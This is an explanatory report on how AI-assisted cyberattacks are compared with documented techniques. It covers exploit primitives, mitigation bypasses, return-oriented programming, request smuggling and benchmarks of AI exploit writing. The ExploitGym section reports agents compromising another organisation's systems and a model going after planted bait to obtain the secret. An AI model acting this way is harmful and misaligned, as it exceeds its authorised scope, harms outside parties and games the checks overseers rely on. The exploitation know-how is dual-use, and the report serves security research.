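# How new AI-assisted cyberattacks are compared with documented attack techniques

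## What an attack on software consists of

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which an AI model does part of the technical work, such as searching a program for flaws, writing code that exploits them, or choosing the next step inside a network. By late 2026, models do all of these, sometimes without a person directing each step. Security researchers disagree about whether AI systems have begun to produce attacks nobody has seen before or only recombine, more quickly, methods that people published years ago.

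In November 2026, as Google was announcing an "era of autonomous attacks", John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and at a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same case at more length. It argues that ransomware, stolen passwords and deceptive emails all predate AI, but that operators now need less time to use them. Google's November findings have made the essay's description of autonomous AI attacks as "largely aspirational" out of date, but Hultquist's remark supports its claim about methods.

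James Kettle, director of research at the web-security company PortSwigger, takes the opposite view. Kettle built a system called the HTTP Terminator to invent attack techniques and try them on live websites, and concludes in *Can AI do novel security research?* that "It worked". PortSwigger sells security-testing tools, one of which the research helped to shape, so the company has an interest in the answer. Its own account, *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026), nonetheless acknowledges that the strongest results came when Kettle stepped back in to help turn one finding into the next idea.

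These claims don't quite conflict, because Hultquist was describing what criminals do and Kettle was describing what a specialist's system can do in a research project. An attack also has several parts, and some can be new while others are old.

### From a crash to control

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the design forbids. Many of the best-studied vulnerabilities are mistakes in handling memory. Most browsers and operating systems are written in C or C++, which leave the programmer to check that data fits in the space set aside for it. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) divided attacks that exploit these mistakes into steps, with six for an attack that takes control of a program. A very simple flaw can illustrate all six.

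Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character user name and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. Portland State University's course page *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explains that this is dangerous because of how memory is laid out. A little beyond the reserved space is the return address, the location where the processor continues when the current piece of code ends. If somebody sends a 200-character name, the program's writing position passes the end of the space (step one), the program writes there anyway (step two), and the extra characters replace the return address (step three). The processor then jumps to the new address. If the characters are random, that address is almost certainly not useful, and the program crashes.

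A crash by itself is mostly a nuisance, but the flaw behind this one gives an attacker an exploit primitive, meaning one limited power, in this case to overwrite memory just past the name. Other flaws let an attacker read private memory or change a value at an address of the attacker's choice. Szekeres and colleagues point out that a single error can lead to more, because the first overwrite can damage another pointer (a stored memory address), which causes a further error when the program uses it.

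To take control of the program rather than just crash it, the attacker has to replace the random characters with the address of the code they want to run (step four). When the function ends, the program loads that address (step five), and the processor runs the code there (step six). In the classic version, the attacker also supplies this code inside the overlong name.

To get from the crash to this result, an attacker must get past the mitigations, which are protections that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. A stack cookie is a secret value placed between the name and the return address. An overrun that reaches the address overwrites the cookie on the way, and the program checks the cookie before it returns. Address space layout randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places, so the attacker does not know which return address to write. With non-executable data,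 the processor refuses to run anything from memory that holds data, which blocks the code hidden in the name. Control-flow integrity compares each jump with a list of legitimate destinations. In 2014 only the first three were in wide use. Windows and Android have since adopted versions of control-flow integrity.

Attackers and researchers have found and published ways past these protections. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (2025) recounts that once processors blocked injected code from running, researchers proposed using code already in memory. The attacker points the return address at an existing function, or strings together small fragments of existing code, a method called return-oriented programming. In *SoK*, the 2013 paper behind the six-step model, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues observed that no rule can stop an attack at that last stage, because a program has to be able to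 run its own code. Cookies and random addresses depend on secrecy, so a second flaw that leaks memory can defeat both. An attack can also succeed without changing the return address, for example if the overrun reaches a stored value that records whether the user is an administrator, since changing that value may be all the attacker wants.

The exploit is the input or program that carries all of this out. Most of the work in writing one is adapting known techniques to the particular program, which depends on what memory lies next to the flaw, which protections are on, and what a leak reveals. For example, return-oriented programming was once a new technique, but someone who uses it today on a previously unknown flaw is writing a new exploit with an established technique.

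### Flaws that crash nothing

A logic flaw is a mistake in a program's rules, such as a wrong assumption about whom to trust. For example, a login page might ask for a password and then a code from the user's phone, but skip the code for any session marked as verified. If another page on the same site marks sessions as verified too early, the login page will skip the code when it shouldn't. Both pages run as their programmers wrote them, and none of the mitigations above apply because no memory is corrupted.

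In 2026, Google found a real case of this general kind in an exploit that attackers had developed with AI. *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (Axios, 2026) reports that the model appeared to have found a hidden trust assumption in a product's login logic, which made it possible to bypass two-factor authentication. Conventional security tools often miss such weaknesses. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, explains that the software is behaving as designed, so its maker has no malfunction to notice.

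Memory flaws and logic flaws therefore take effort at different stages. A memory flaw may be easy to notice because it crashes the program, but then take weeks to exploit. With a logic flaw, the hard part is often noticing the bad assumption, after which an ordinary request to the website may be enough to exploit it. Memory corruption is better studied, but it made up only about 35 percent of the flaws in Google's review. The others included logic errors, faulty access checks and cases where a program runs a user's text as a command.

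### Chains and what comes after them

An attacker often needs more than one exploit. Browsers run the code that handles web pages inside a sandbox, a confined area with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over that code still cannot read the rest of the device. Attackers usually get around this with an exploit chain, which uses several vulnerabilities or primitives in sequence to reach a goal that none reaches alone. Charrier and colleagues describe a chain against Android phones that used three flaws. The first was in the part of Chrome that processes web pages. The second, in a Qualcomm graphics library, gave the attackers control of Chrome's graphics process. The third was in the graphics driver, which is part of the core of the operating system.

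A single flaw is hard to judge on its own because attackers can chain it with others. The security company Palo Alto Networks tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026 and found 75 bugs, compared with its usual five to ten a month. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's researchers also saw the models link seemingly minor flaws into working attacks. A defender who repairs only the flaws that look serious would remain exposed to such attacks. But each link in a chain has to work for the attack to succeed, and CSIS notes that each is also a chance to catch the intruder.

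Even a complete chain usually gives the attacker access to only one machine, which security staff call initial access. The intruder then looks around, collects passwords, gains higher permissions, moves to other machines (lateral movement) and copies or destroys data. Matthews reports that in 2026 Google found a criminal's server that held stolen data alongside tools for searching networks, breaking into accounts and installing malicious software. Much of this needs no vulnerability in the strict sense. According to figures that CSIS cites, 82 percent of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malicious software, and many attackers logged in with a stolen password.

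### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a bug and exploiting it are separate skills, but claims about AI often don't distinguish between them. *Exploit mitigation* (Xu, 2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, describes them as two functions. Discovery takes code and returns a bug, while exploitation takes code, a set of known bugs and a goal, and returns an action that achieves the goal. The goal matters because the same bug may be useless for one goal and sufficient for another.

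Models have not advanced equally at finding flaws and exploiting them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the model turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for the company's previous flagship. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, also found a clear jump in exploitation. It was less certain about discovery, because earlier models were already good at it and the surge in reported flaws coincided with a surge in spending on the search.

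The distinction also separates zero-days from n-days. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not patched. (Google's yearly counts include only those that somebody exploited before a patch came out.) An n-day is publicly known and usually has a patch, but is still present wherever nobody has installed the patch. Somebody has already discovered the n-day, and the patch shows which lines were wrong, so the attacker only needs to build an exploit before the victims update.

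The server that Google found held a tool for n-day attacks called exploit_agent. It examined software updates, identified the weaknesses they repaired and wrote attacks on machines that had not installed the updates. Google did not disclose how many break-ins succeeded, and it noted that some AI-written exploits fail. Still, n-day attacks rely mainly on exploitation, the skill in which recent gains are clearest, and they do not require an unknown flaw.

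### How an agent works on the task

An agent is an AI model that runs tools in a loop, sees the results and decides its next step. The loop lets an agent test whether a suspected flaw is real. In 2025 people mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and report any bugs, and the reports, which were often plausible but wrong, flooded the programmes through which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes a simple arrangement of agents in four stages. The first agent reads the source code file by file and lists hundreds of possible flaws. The second looks for an input that makes the program reach each suspect line, which eliminates many false alarms. The third varies those inputs until something crashes, and the fourth tries to turn the crash into control of the program, getting past the mitigations as it encounters them.

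At each stage the agent needs a verifier, an automatic check of whether an attempted exploit or technique worked. Epoch AI's review describes several in the standard tests of AI hacking. CyberGym requires an input that crashes a program with a known flaw, then runs the input on the repaired version. If that crashes too, a different flaw was the cause and the attempt does not count. In ExploitGym, the agent's code must obtain a secret string to prove that it ran. ExploitBench also measures partial progress, using a ladder of 16 capabilities that is in effect a list of primitives with full control at the top.

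With a check like these, an agent can fail many times and keep trying. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher discussed in Willison's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), attributes the agents' success to stored knowledge, pattern matching and brute force. The experiment in Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* fits that description. Heelan gave agents a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter, switched on various modern mitigations and set concrete goals, such as writing a file. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios. *The AIpocalypse* traces the stored knowledge to people's research papers, conference talks and write-ups of hacking competitions, which supports the recombination view. Recombination may be so effective because many mitigations work by making exploitation tedious, and tedium is only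 a small obstacle for an agent.

This method is less effective at finding logic flaws. A crash is obvious, but a program that lets in the wrong user looks the same as one that lets in the right user unless somebody has already specified who should have access.

### How much human attackers reuse

Human exploit developers learn from the same papers and talks, and they mostly reuse known methods. The best evidence comes from Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days used in real attacks. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone (2022) judged only two of the 58 zero-days that came to light that year to be novel. Thirty-nine were memory corruption flaws, mostly of very familiar kinds. One flaw in Chrome's audio code closely resembled one that attackers had used in the same component two years earlier.

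Other years look similar. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of that year's cases were closely related to publicly known flaws, and Stone (2022) put the share at half or more for the first part of 2022. Many existed because the software maker had not fully fixed the earlier flaw, so attackers needed only a small variation. All these counts cover only detected attacks. A truly new method may be the least likely to be detected, and Stone concedes that nobody can know what share is missing.

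Even so, an AI system that used published methods for 56 of 58 exploits would be doing what skilled, well-funded people did in 2021, so it would be odd to fault it for lacking originality.

Both exceptions were part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through Apple's messaging service. The attackers got in through an integer overflow, a textbook error in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The Project Zero researchers who analyzed the exploit built on this flaw considered it among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. The second part of the attack escaped the sandbox using only logic flaws, which Stone had rarely seen in a real attack. A list of vulnerability classes would put the initial flaw under integer overflow, a category that is decades old.

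## How security researchers judge whether an attack is new

Stone counted FORCEDENTRY as novel even though it began with a decades-old type of error. When researchers call an attack new, they may mean that the flaw, the combination of flaws, the method, or the whole kind of attack is new. The four grades below separate these meanings. They follow distinctions researchers make in practice but are not an official standard, and people in the field use the words loosely.

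| Grade | What nobody had described before | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | A particular flaw of a known kind | The flaw in Chrome's audio code that resembled one from two years earlier |
| New chain | A particular sequence of flaws or primitives, each of a known kind | The three-flaw attack on Android phones |
| New technique | A method that works against more than one target | Return-oriented programming in 2007 |
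| New class | A kind of flaw or attack with its own root cause | HTTP request smuggling in 2005 |

The order reflects how widely a discovery applies beyond the place where it was made. It does not reflect danger, since a new instance in a widely used program can do more harm than a new class that affects almost nobody. Each institution that records attacks looks at a different part of this scale, so the same attack can be new to one and old to another.

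### Numbers for flaws and names for their types

The most common evidence of a new discovery is a CVE number. The CVE Program keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and authorises software makers, researchers and others to assign the numbers. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) treat two flaws as separate mainly if one can be fixed without fixing the other. If a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow happens first, the two count as one vulnerability. If ten products contain the same faulty code, they share one number. But if ten teams independently make the same mistake in their own code, each product should get its own number, so several CVE numbers can describe the same kind of mistake.

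A CVE number is therefore evidence only of a new instance. The rules also leave out some important discoveries. A way around an exploit mitigation does not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the mitigation is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation is flawed. A researcher could find a general way past non-executable data that changes how people write exploits, and get no CVE number for it. When an attack chains several flaws together, each flaw can get a number but the chain does not. The many exploits that Heelan's agents wrote all used the same flaw, which would get one number at most.

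Each CVE record must also include the type or cause of the flaw. The CVE Program recommends taking this from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types. By this test, a flaw that fits an existing entry isn't new, even if the exploit is original, but one that fits no entry might belong to a new class. New types can also appear without a clever discovery. For example, faster computers can make a once-safe encryption method insecure, and the program's rules allow such a change to be treated as a new type of vulnerability.

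### A catalogue of what attackers do

ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists what attackers do, such as breaking in, stealing passwords and destroying data, rather than the flaws they exploit. According to its *Contribute* page, MITRE adds a technique only if real attackers have used it. This excludes laboratory demonstrations and methods that only red teams (people an organisation hires to attack it as a test) have tried. Anyone proposing a technique must provide evidence of its use, name the closest existing entries and explain how it differs from them.

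MITRE has not always required evidence that attackers have used a technique before adding it to ATT&CK. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that the catalogue also draws on published research into techniques close to what attackers commonly do, because attackers often adopt new methods quickly. In a paper on the design of ATT&CK, MITRE (2020) also allowed for published methods with no known use by attackers. If evidence of real use were required, a technique that an AI system invented and proved in an authorised test would stay out of the catalogue until a criminal or a spy used it.

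A behaviour doesn't get its own ATT&CK entry just because attackers have used it. The design paper lists questions for deciding whether to add a technique, add a sub-technique (a more specific way of carrying out an existing one) or widen an old entry. Several of the questions are about defence, such as whether the behaviour needs a different detection method or mitigation, and whether defenders would think of it separately. This makes the catalogue useful for planning defences but too coarse to measure originality. For example, the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application covers break-ins through vulnerable software that is open to the internet. If an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in a web server in a way nobody had seen before, the attack would probably still be listed as another example of that technique. So even if every step of an AI-assisted attack has an ATT&CK entry, the exploit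 used in one of those steps could still be original.

### Payment and prestige

Bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders who find flaws, generally reward the first person to report a flaw and mark later reports as duplicates. Companies compare each report with those they have already received, most of which are private, so a researcher can find a flaw independently and still be told it is a duplicate. The age of the method hardly matters. In 2019 Kettle earned more than $70,000 in bounties with new variants of a 2005 attack, as Kettle's *HTTP Desync Attacks* recounts.

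Conference reviewers care more about the method. They compare a submission with the earlier work they know, both at academic meetings such as ACM CCS, which published the first paper on return-oriented programming, and at industry events such as Black Hat, where Kettle has presented.

PortSwigger's yearly list of web hacking techniques has more explicit criteria. In *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, Kettle (2026) called for nominations of "novel, practical techniques that can be re-applied to different systems". Kettle contrasted Log4Shell, a famous flaw in one piece of software, with JNDI injection, the technique behind it. Flaws like Log4Shell typically lose their value with age, while the technique can work again elsewhere. Refinements of known attack classes also qualify.

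The annual top 10 list of web hacking techniques is chosen by a combination of community vote and expert judgement. *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024* began with 121 nominations, which Kettle cut to 103, removing some that were valuable but not innovative. The next year, a community vote narrowed 63 nominations to 15 finalists, and a panel of five specialists, including Kettle, picked the top ten. According to *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, the winner, Vladislav Korchagin, adapted old methods from SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. He applied them to template injection, a similar attack on the software that fills in web pages. The runner-up turned a niche weakness of particular programming frameworks into a general method.

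Both recombine or extend known ideas, and specialists ranked them above everything else that year. Researchers therefore accept some recombinations as techniques in their own right, and two well-documented cases help show when they do.

### Return-oriented programming

Security researchers accept return-oriented programming as a new technique, although most of its parts were old. It grew out of return-into-libc, in which attackers pointed the return address at existing functions, usually in libc, the standard C library that nearly every Unix program loads.

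*Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, traces the idea to a programmer known as Solar Designer in 1997. By 2001 others had called several functions in a row, combined them with short fragments of existing code, and produced simple loops. In 2005 Krahmer built attacks from what he called borrowed code chunks.

Defenders still thought return-into-libc was weaker than injecting code. Shacham (2007) gives two reasons in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*. An attacker could call one function after another but could not branch, that is, choose the next step based on the result of the last one. The library's maintainers could also remove the functions most useful to attackers.

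Shacham got around both limits by calling no functions. The attack uses code fragments only two or three instructions long, each ending in a return instruction. The attacker controls the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its return addresses, and fills it with a list of the fragments' addresses. Each return then sends the processor to the next fragment on the list. Shacham grouped the fragments into gadgets that each do one job, such as loading a value, adding two numbers or branching. Together, the gadgets can carry out any computation.

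Removing the fragments is difficult because many occur by accident. On Intel's x86 processors, instructions vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts reading one byte late finds different instructions. Shacham compares this to finding the word "head" inside "the address". A search of one version of libc turned up thousands of usable sequences.

Shacham's method differed from earlier combinations in two ways. The assembled fragments could do something that the earlier attacks could not, and Shacham gave a general reason why the method should work on any sufficiently large body of x86 code. Roemer and colleagues then built a working version for SPARC, a very different processor whose instructions all have the same length, and other researchers extended the method to several more processors. The method became a technique because other people could rebuild it elsewhere,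 whereas an arrangement of fragments that worked in only one program would have been a new exploit.

Even so, the boundary was unclear to specialists. Many researchers began using the new name, "return-oriented programming", for every attack that reuses existing code. Roemer and colleagues responded in a section headed "What Is Not Our Contribution". They wrote that if the name is meant that broadly, the credit belongs to Solar Designer and other earlier researchers. They claimed credit only for proving that an attacker can perform any computation without injecting code.

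They also conceded that this made little practical difference on most computers at the time. On those machines, an attacker could use the older methods to make an area of memory executable and then run ordinary injected code in it. The full technique, including its most original part, was needed only where the attacker could not change memory permissions, as on the iPhone and one model of voting machine.

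### HTTP request smuggling

Large websites often receive visitors' requests at a front-end server, which forwards them over a shared connection to a back-end server. Both servers must identify the same end point for each request. In HTTP request smuggling, the attacker sends a request whose length the two servers interpret differently. The back-end server treats the leftover part as the beginning of the next request, which may come from another visitor. The attacker can then alter that visitor's request or, in some cases, capture their login details.

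The security company Watchfire published HTTP request smuggling in June 2005. Segal (2005) announced it on a mailing list in *A new whitepaper by Watchfire*, with an abstract that called it a "new web entity attack technique". Amit Klein, one of its four inventors, recalls in *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020* (Klein, 2020) that little happened for almost a decade, until Regis Leroy returned to the subject in 2015. Kettle, who brought the method to much wider attention in 2019, attributes the neglect to its reputation for being difficult and causing collateral damage, since testing a busy site could corrupt real visitors' requests.

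Kettle kept the central idea but applied it differently. One original way to create a disagreement was to state two different lengths in one request, but by 2019 many servers rejected such requests. Kettle instead used chunked encoding, which sends a message in pieces that each state their own size. The web's technical specification implied that servers could accept a request with both a total length and chunked encoding, so few refused it. Small irregularities could then hide the chunked encoding from one server but not the other.

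Kettle also devised a safer test that makes a vulnerable back-end wait for data that never arrives. The delay reveals the flaw with almost no risk to other visitors. Kettle used these methods to compromise real systems, including PayPal's login page.

Kettle's attack had the same root cause as the one from 2005, so it was not a new class of attack. But its hidden encodings and timing test count as new techniques because they worked on many targets. A combination of known parts can become a technique if it works beyond one target and either gives attackers a capability no one expected from those parts, as Shacham's did, or makes a known attack reliable enough for general use, as Kettle's did.

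An attack's grade can also change later. Watchfire announced its attack as a technique, but by 2026 Kettle was calling it an attack class because researchers had added so many variants. Kettle's earlier paper, *Browser-Powered Desync Attacks*, had extended it to websites with only one server by launching the attack from the victim's own browser.

Klein's 2020 paper shows that a small step can still count as new. It presents five attack variants, tested on common servers and proxies (programs that pass on web traffic). The team behind one proxy, Squid, gave two of these variants the same CVE number, so Klein's two discoveries are a single entry in the CVE catalogue. One of the two was already on a list of test inputs in PortSwigger's software, but Klein knew of no published attack that had succeeded with it, so only the demonstration was new.

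### Kettle's conditions for original research

Kettle expected critics to say that the HTTP Terminator's discoveries were not original, so the project focused on desync attacks, the newer name for request smuggling, which Kettle had studied for four years. Kettle also described how to judge a new trigger, meaning an input that makes the two servers interpret the same request differently.

A trigger that works on several different HTTP servers is a strong sign of a significant discovery. If it works on only one, it may just exploit a mistake by that server's programmers. This distinction is similar to the one between a new technique and a new instance of a known technique.

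Kettle also treats an idea as only a research lead until somebody has proved it on a third party's live website. A desync attack depends on how two servers behave together, so an AI model that reads one server's code can easily produce original inputs that don't work in any realistic setup. Klein had run into the same difficulty with some inputs that made a server or proxy behave strangely. Klein could not find a second product that would make the behaviour exploitable, and published these cases as challenges for other researchers.

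Taken literally, Kettle's requirement for a live site is strict. Klein demonstrated the 2020 variants on products chosen for the study, not on other people's websites, so the rule would class them as leads even though software makers issued fixes for them. Kettle's rule is still easier to meet than MITRE's, because a researcher can demonstrate the method on a site that permits testing, without waiting for a criminal to use it.

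Requiring an attack to work on several servers and on a live site filters out trivial and impractical results, but it doesn't directly test originality. A trick from 2005 could meet both conditions today, so somebody still has to check whether the idea has appeared before.

### Why earlier work is hard to rule out

That check can cover only what people have recorded, so in practice a "new" attack is one that nobody has found in the public record. Practitioners never wrote down a good deal of what they know. Kettle, for example, had invented and tried out a way to detect how a front-end server alters requests, but had never published it. Anyone else who published the method would have appeared to be first. Criminals and intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to keep quiet, and MITRE notes that most discovered incidents never become public. Other knowledge is public but easy to miss, like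 the input that Klein found in a software tool rather than a paper.

Attacks developed with AI are harder to judge because the model's training data may already contain the method. When Kettle first asked a model for new triggers, many of the results looked like copies of Kettle's own published research. The model cannot reliably identify where an idea came from, and its training data is too large for any judge to search. Keyword searches can also miss earlier work because names change. A search for "desync" could miss the papers on "request smuggling", and a search for "return-oriented programming" could miss Krahmer's "borrowed code chunks".

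Testing a model on an unknown flaw, as Heelan did, only partly rules out copying. The model cannot have seen an exploit for that flaw, but it may have seen every technique the exploit uses. Kettle applied a stricter control by testing whether models could invent an unpublished detection method. A model that succeeds cannot have copied Kettle's account, since none was published, but someone else may have described the same idea.

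Judges who do not know the literature can also mistake an old method for a new one. The best of those first triggers were unoriginal, but Kettle warns that they were obscure enough to look original to a newcomer. Specialists are better placed to recognize old methods, but they are few and often have a stake in the answer. Kettle, for example, designed the HTTP Terminator and judged its results, and also helps choose the yearly list of techniques.

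Specialists can also reasonably disagree about how much an attack can overlap with earlier work and still count as new. One idea Kettle considers among the project's most important is that servers may process incoming requests using rules meant for responses. Kettle searched for earlier versions and found that Orange Tsai had published a related attack on the Apache web server. Kettle considered the overlap partial because Tsai had not turned the attack into a method that works across different servers. Shacham's work went beyond its predecessors in a similar way. A stricter judge could still give Tsai more of the credit, much as Roemer and colleagues did for Solar Designer.

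## Controlled tests of AI exploit writing

In a controlled test, researchers choose the flaw, decide which protections are on, and record everything the agent does. They can then see which parts of an attack the AI model worked out for itself, which is hard to establish after a real break-in.

AI agents mostly failed these tests in 2025. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best agents exploited no more than 13 percent of the web application flaws in CVE-Bench, and that the top score on *CyberGym* (2025) was 20 percent, even though its 1,507 tasks require only a crash. By June 2026, three models had passed 80 percent on CyberGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and Epoch AI suspects little room is left to improve.

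Several tests published since January 2026 go further. They start from a known flaw and ask the agent to take control of the program.

### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

In the January 2026 experiment, Heelan used QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter with a previously unknown flaw that one of Heelan's own agents had found. Heelan then built exploit-writing agents on two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The six scenarios differed in which mitigations were on and in what the exploit had to achieve, such as opening a command shell or connecting back to an attacker's server. Some added restrictions, like the agent not knowing how the program's memory was arranged at the start.

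GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Both began by reading source code, debugging, and using trial and error to turn the flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory. Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan allowed ten runs per agent and 30 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a particular text to a particular file with all of these protections in place:

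- address space layout randomisation and non-executable memory
- full RELRO, which makes the program's table of library addresses read-only
- fine-grained control-flow integrity on QuickJS itself
- a hardware shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses that the processor checks at every return
- a seccomp sandbox, a Linux filter on what a program may ask of the operating system, which here stopped it from starting a shell
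- a version of QuickJS from which Heelan had removed every function for using files or the operating system

Writing a file takes several function calls in a row. Attackers would normally link them with return-oriented programming, but the shadow stack prevents that. GPT-5.2 instead linked seven calls through the exit handler, which runs a list of functions when a program closes and is part of glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The successful run took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so the total was closer to $150.

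The agents used known weaknesses in the protections and gaps in how people deploy them, as human exploit developers also do. Heelan considered each complete chain new, but did not claim that the agents had broken any mitigation in a new, general way. On the four grades, the flaw is a new instance and the exploits are new chains. The "new chain" grade is easy to reach in this setting, because any working exploit for an unknown flaw is new by definition.

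The exit-handler solution might deserve a higher grade. Heelan had never seen it and found no written example, but would not be surprised if professionals or players in hacking competitions already knew it. It might also work against other Linux programs, since many use glibc. The experiment did not show this, so the solution remains a new chain that could turn out to be a technique.

QuickJS is also a fairly easy target. The JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and as complex. Heelan considered success against them likely but unproven.

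### When more computing buys more exploits

Heelan concluded that an attacker's ability to write exploits will soon be limited by how many tokens they can pay for, rather than by how many skilled people they employ. This shift, which Heelan calls industrialisation, depends on two conditions. The agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, which requires suitable tools, a place to run them, and a model good enough to learn from what it observes. The agent must also have a fast and accurate way to verify its solutions.

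Exploit writing meets both conditions unusually well. For instance, QuickJS has no ordinary way to open a network connection or start another program. In the shell scenario, Heelan's verifier waited for a connection on the same computer and tried to send a command through the new shell. A connection meant the exploit had worked, so no one had to read the code to check.

It also helps if the agent can search for an exploit offline. It can crash its own copy of QuickJS repeatedly without anyone noticing, and the attacker then uses only the exploit that worked. Inside a defended network, much of the search has to happen on the victim's machines. One wrong action while moving between computers, keeping access or copying out data can alert the defenders. If they then remove the intruder, the agent can't use more tokens to try again.

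Heelan therefore treats the QuickJS results as weak evidence about this later part of an attack. Heelan thinks a better sign would be companies selling agents that fully automate the work of the engineers who keep large computer systems running. Those engineers face a similar problem, because a single wrong command can destroy a live database.

### ExploitGym

Heelan's experiment covered one flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers 898 real flaws, all already patched. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux.

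For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the problem, but not the patch. It has two hours and one attempt to turn that input into an exploit that runs code without permission. Once the agent has retrieved the secret string, another AI model checks the record of the attempt to see whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. The researchers had access to versions without the usual safeguards. When they restored OpenAI's default safeguards, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

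The judge makes a large difference to the results. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it used a flaw other than the one assigned. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another. The benchmark counts these as failures so that models face the same problem, but the second flaw would be just as useful to a real attacker.

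Researchers checked 58 attempts by hand. The Claude-based version of the judge gave different results on two of them, both times giving credit for an unrelated flaw. Only that version scored Mythos Preview, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

Agents can also look for the secret outside the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents running ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI later placed bait around some of the hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, went after the bait in about half the tests, while the next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. A verifier that checks only for the secret string would reward this behaviour, so Heelan's condition of an accurate verifier is harder to meet than it sounds.

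### What an ExploitGym score means

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17.5 percent. That understates its ability, because many of the flaws cannot lead to code execution. Some may only crash the program in a way that gives an attacker nothing useful, and Wang and colleagues did not filter these out. They told Epoch AI privately that perhaps 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow code execution with mitigations off. That would put Mythos Preview's success rate on exploitable flaws at 25 to 29 percent, or 26.9 percent at the midpoint of the estimate (about 584 flaws).

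ExploitGym's main results come from programs with important protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then turned the protections on and retested each model only on the tasks it had already solved.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with mitigations off | 157 | 120 |
| Share of all 898 flaws | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| Share of the estimated 584 exploitable flaws | 26.9% | 20.6% |
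| Successes that remained with mitigations on | 45 | 21 |
| Share of all 898 flaws | 5.0% | 2.3% |

With protections on, fewer than a third of Mythos Preview's successes remained, 45 in all. That count may be slightly low, since an agent had only one attempt and could not retry a flaw it had missed. Even so, an exploit that works only with protections off is often unfinished.

In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 took control of V8 with the protections turned off. It started with five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a special developer version of V8 and caused a harmless error on the normal version. The agent found a variation that read beyond the end of an object, used it to gain the ability to read any memory in the process, and then took control. The flaw became known in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. When the researchers turned the protections back on, GPT-5.4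 could no longer take control.

### ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley kept the mitigations on from the start. Their benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 V8 flaws reported in 2024 or later. Chrome's developers have protected V8 heavily, and Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws, even after the patch is public.

ExploitGym records only success or failure. ExploitBench shows where an agent gets stuck, using a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers. The V8 heap sandbox, a fenced-off region of memory for a web page's objects, is an important boundary between tiers 3 and 2. It is separate from the larger sandbox around the browser's page-handling code. The table shows, for three of the models, the number of flaws (out of 41) on which each model reached each stage.

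| Stage | What the agent must show | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5 | An input that runs the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Tier 4 | An input that triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Tier 3 | Primitives inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Tier 2 | Primitives that reach outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Tier 1, partial | Sending the processor to a chosen address | 18 | 1 | 0 |
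| Tier 1, full | Running chosen code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

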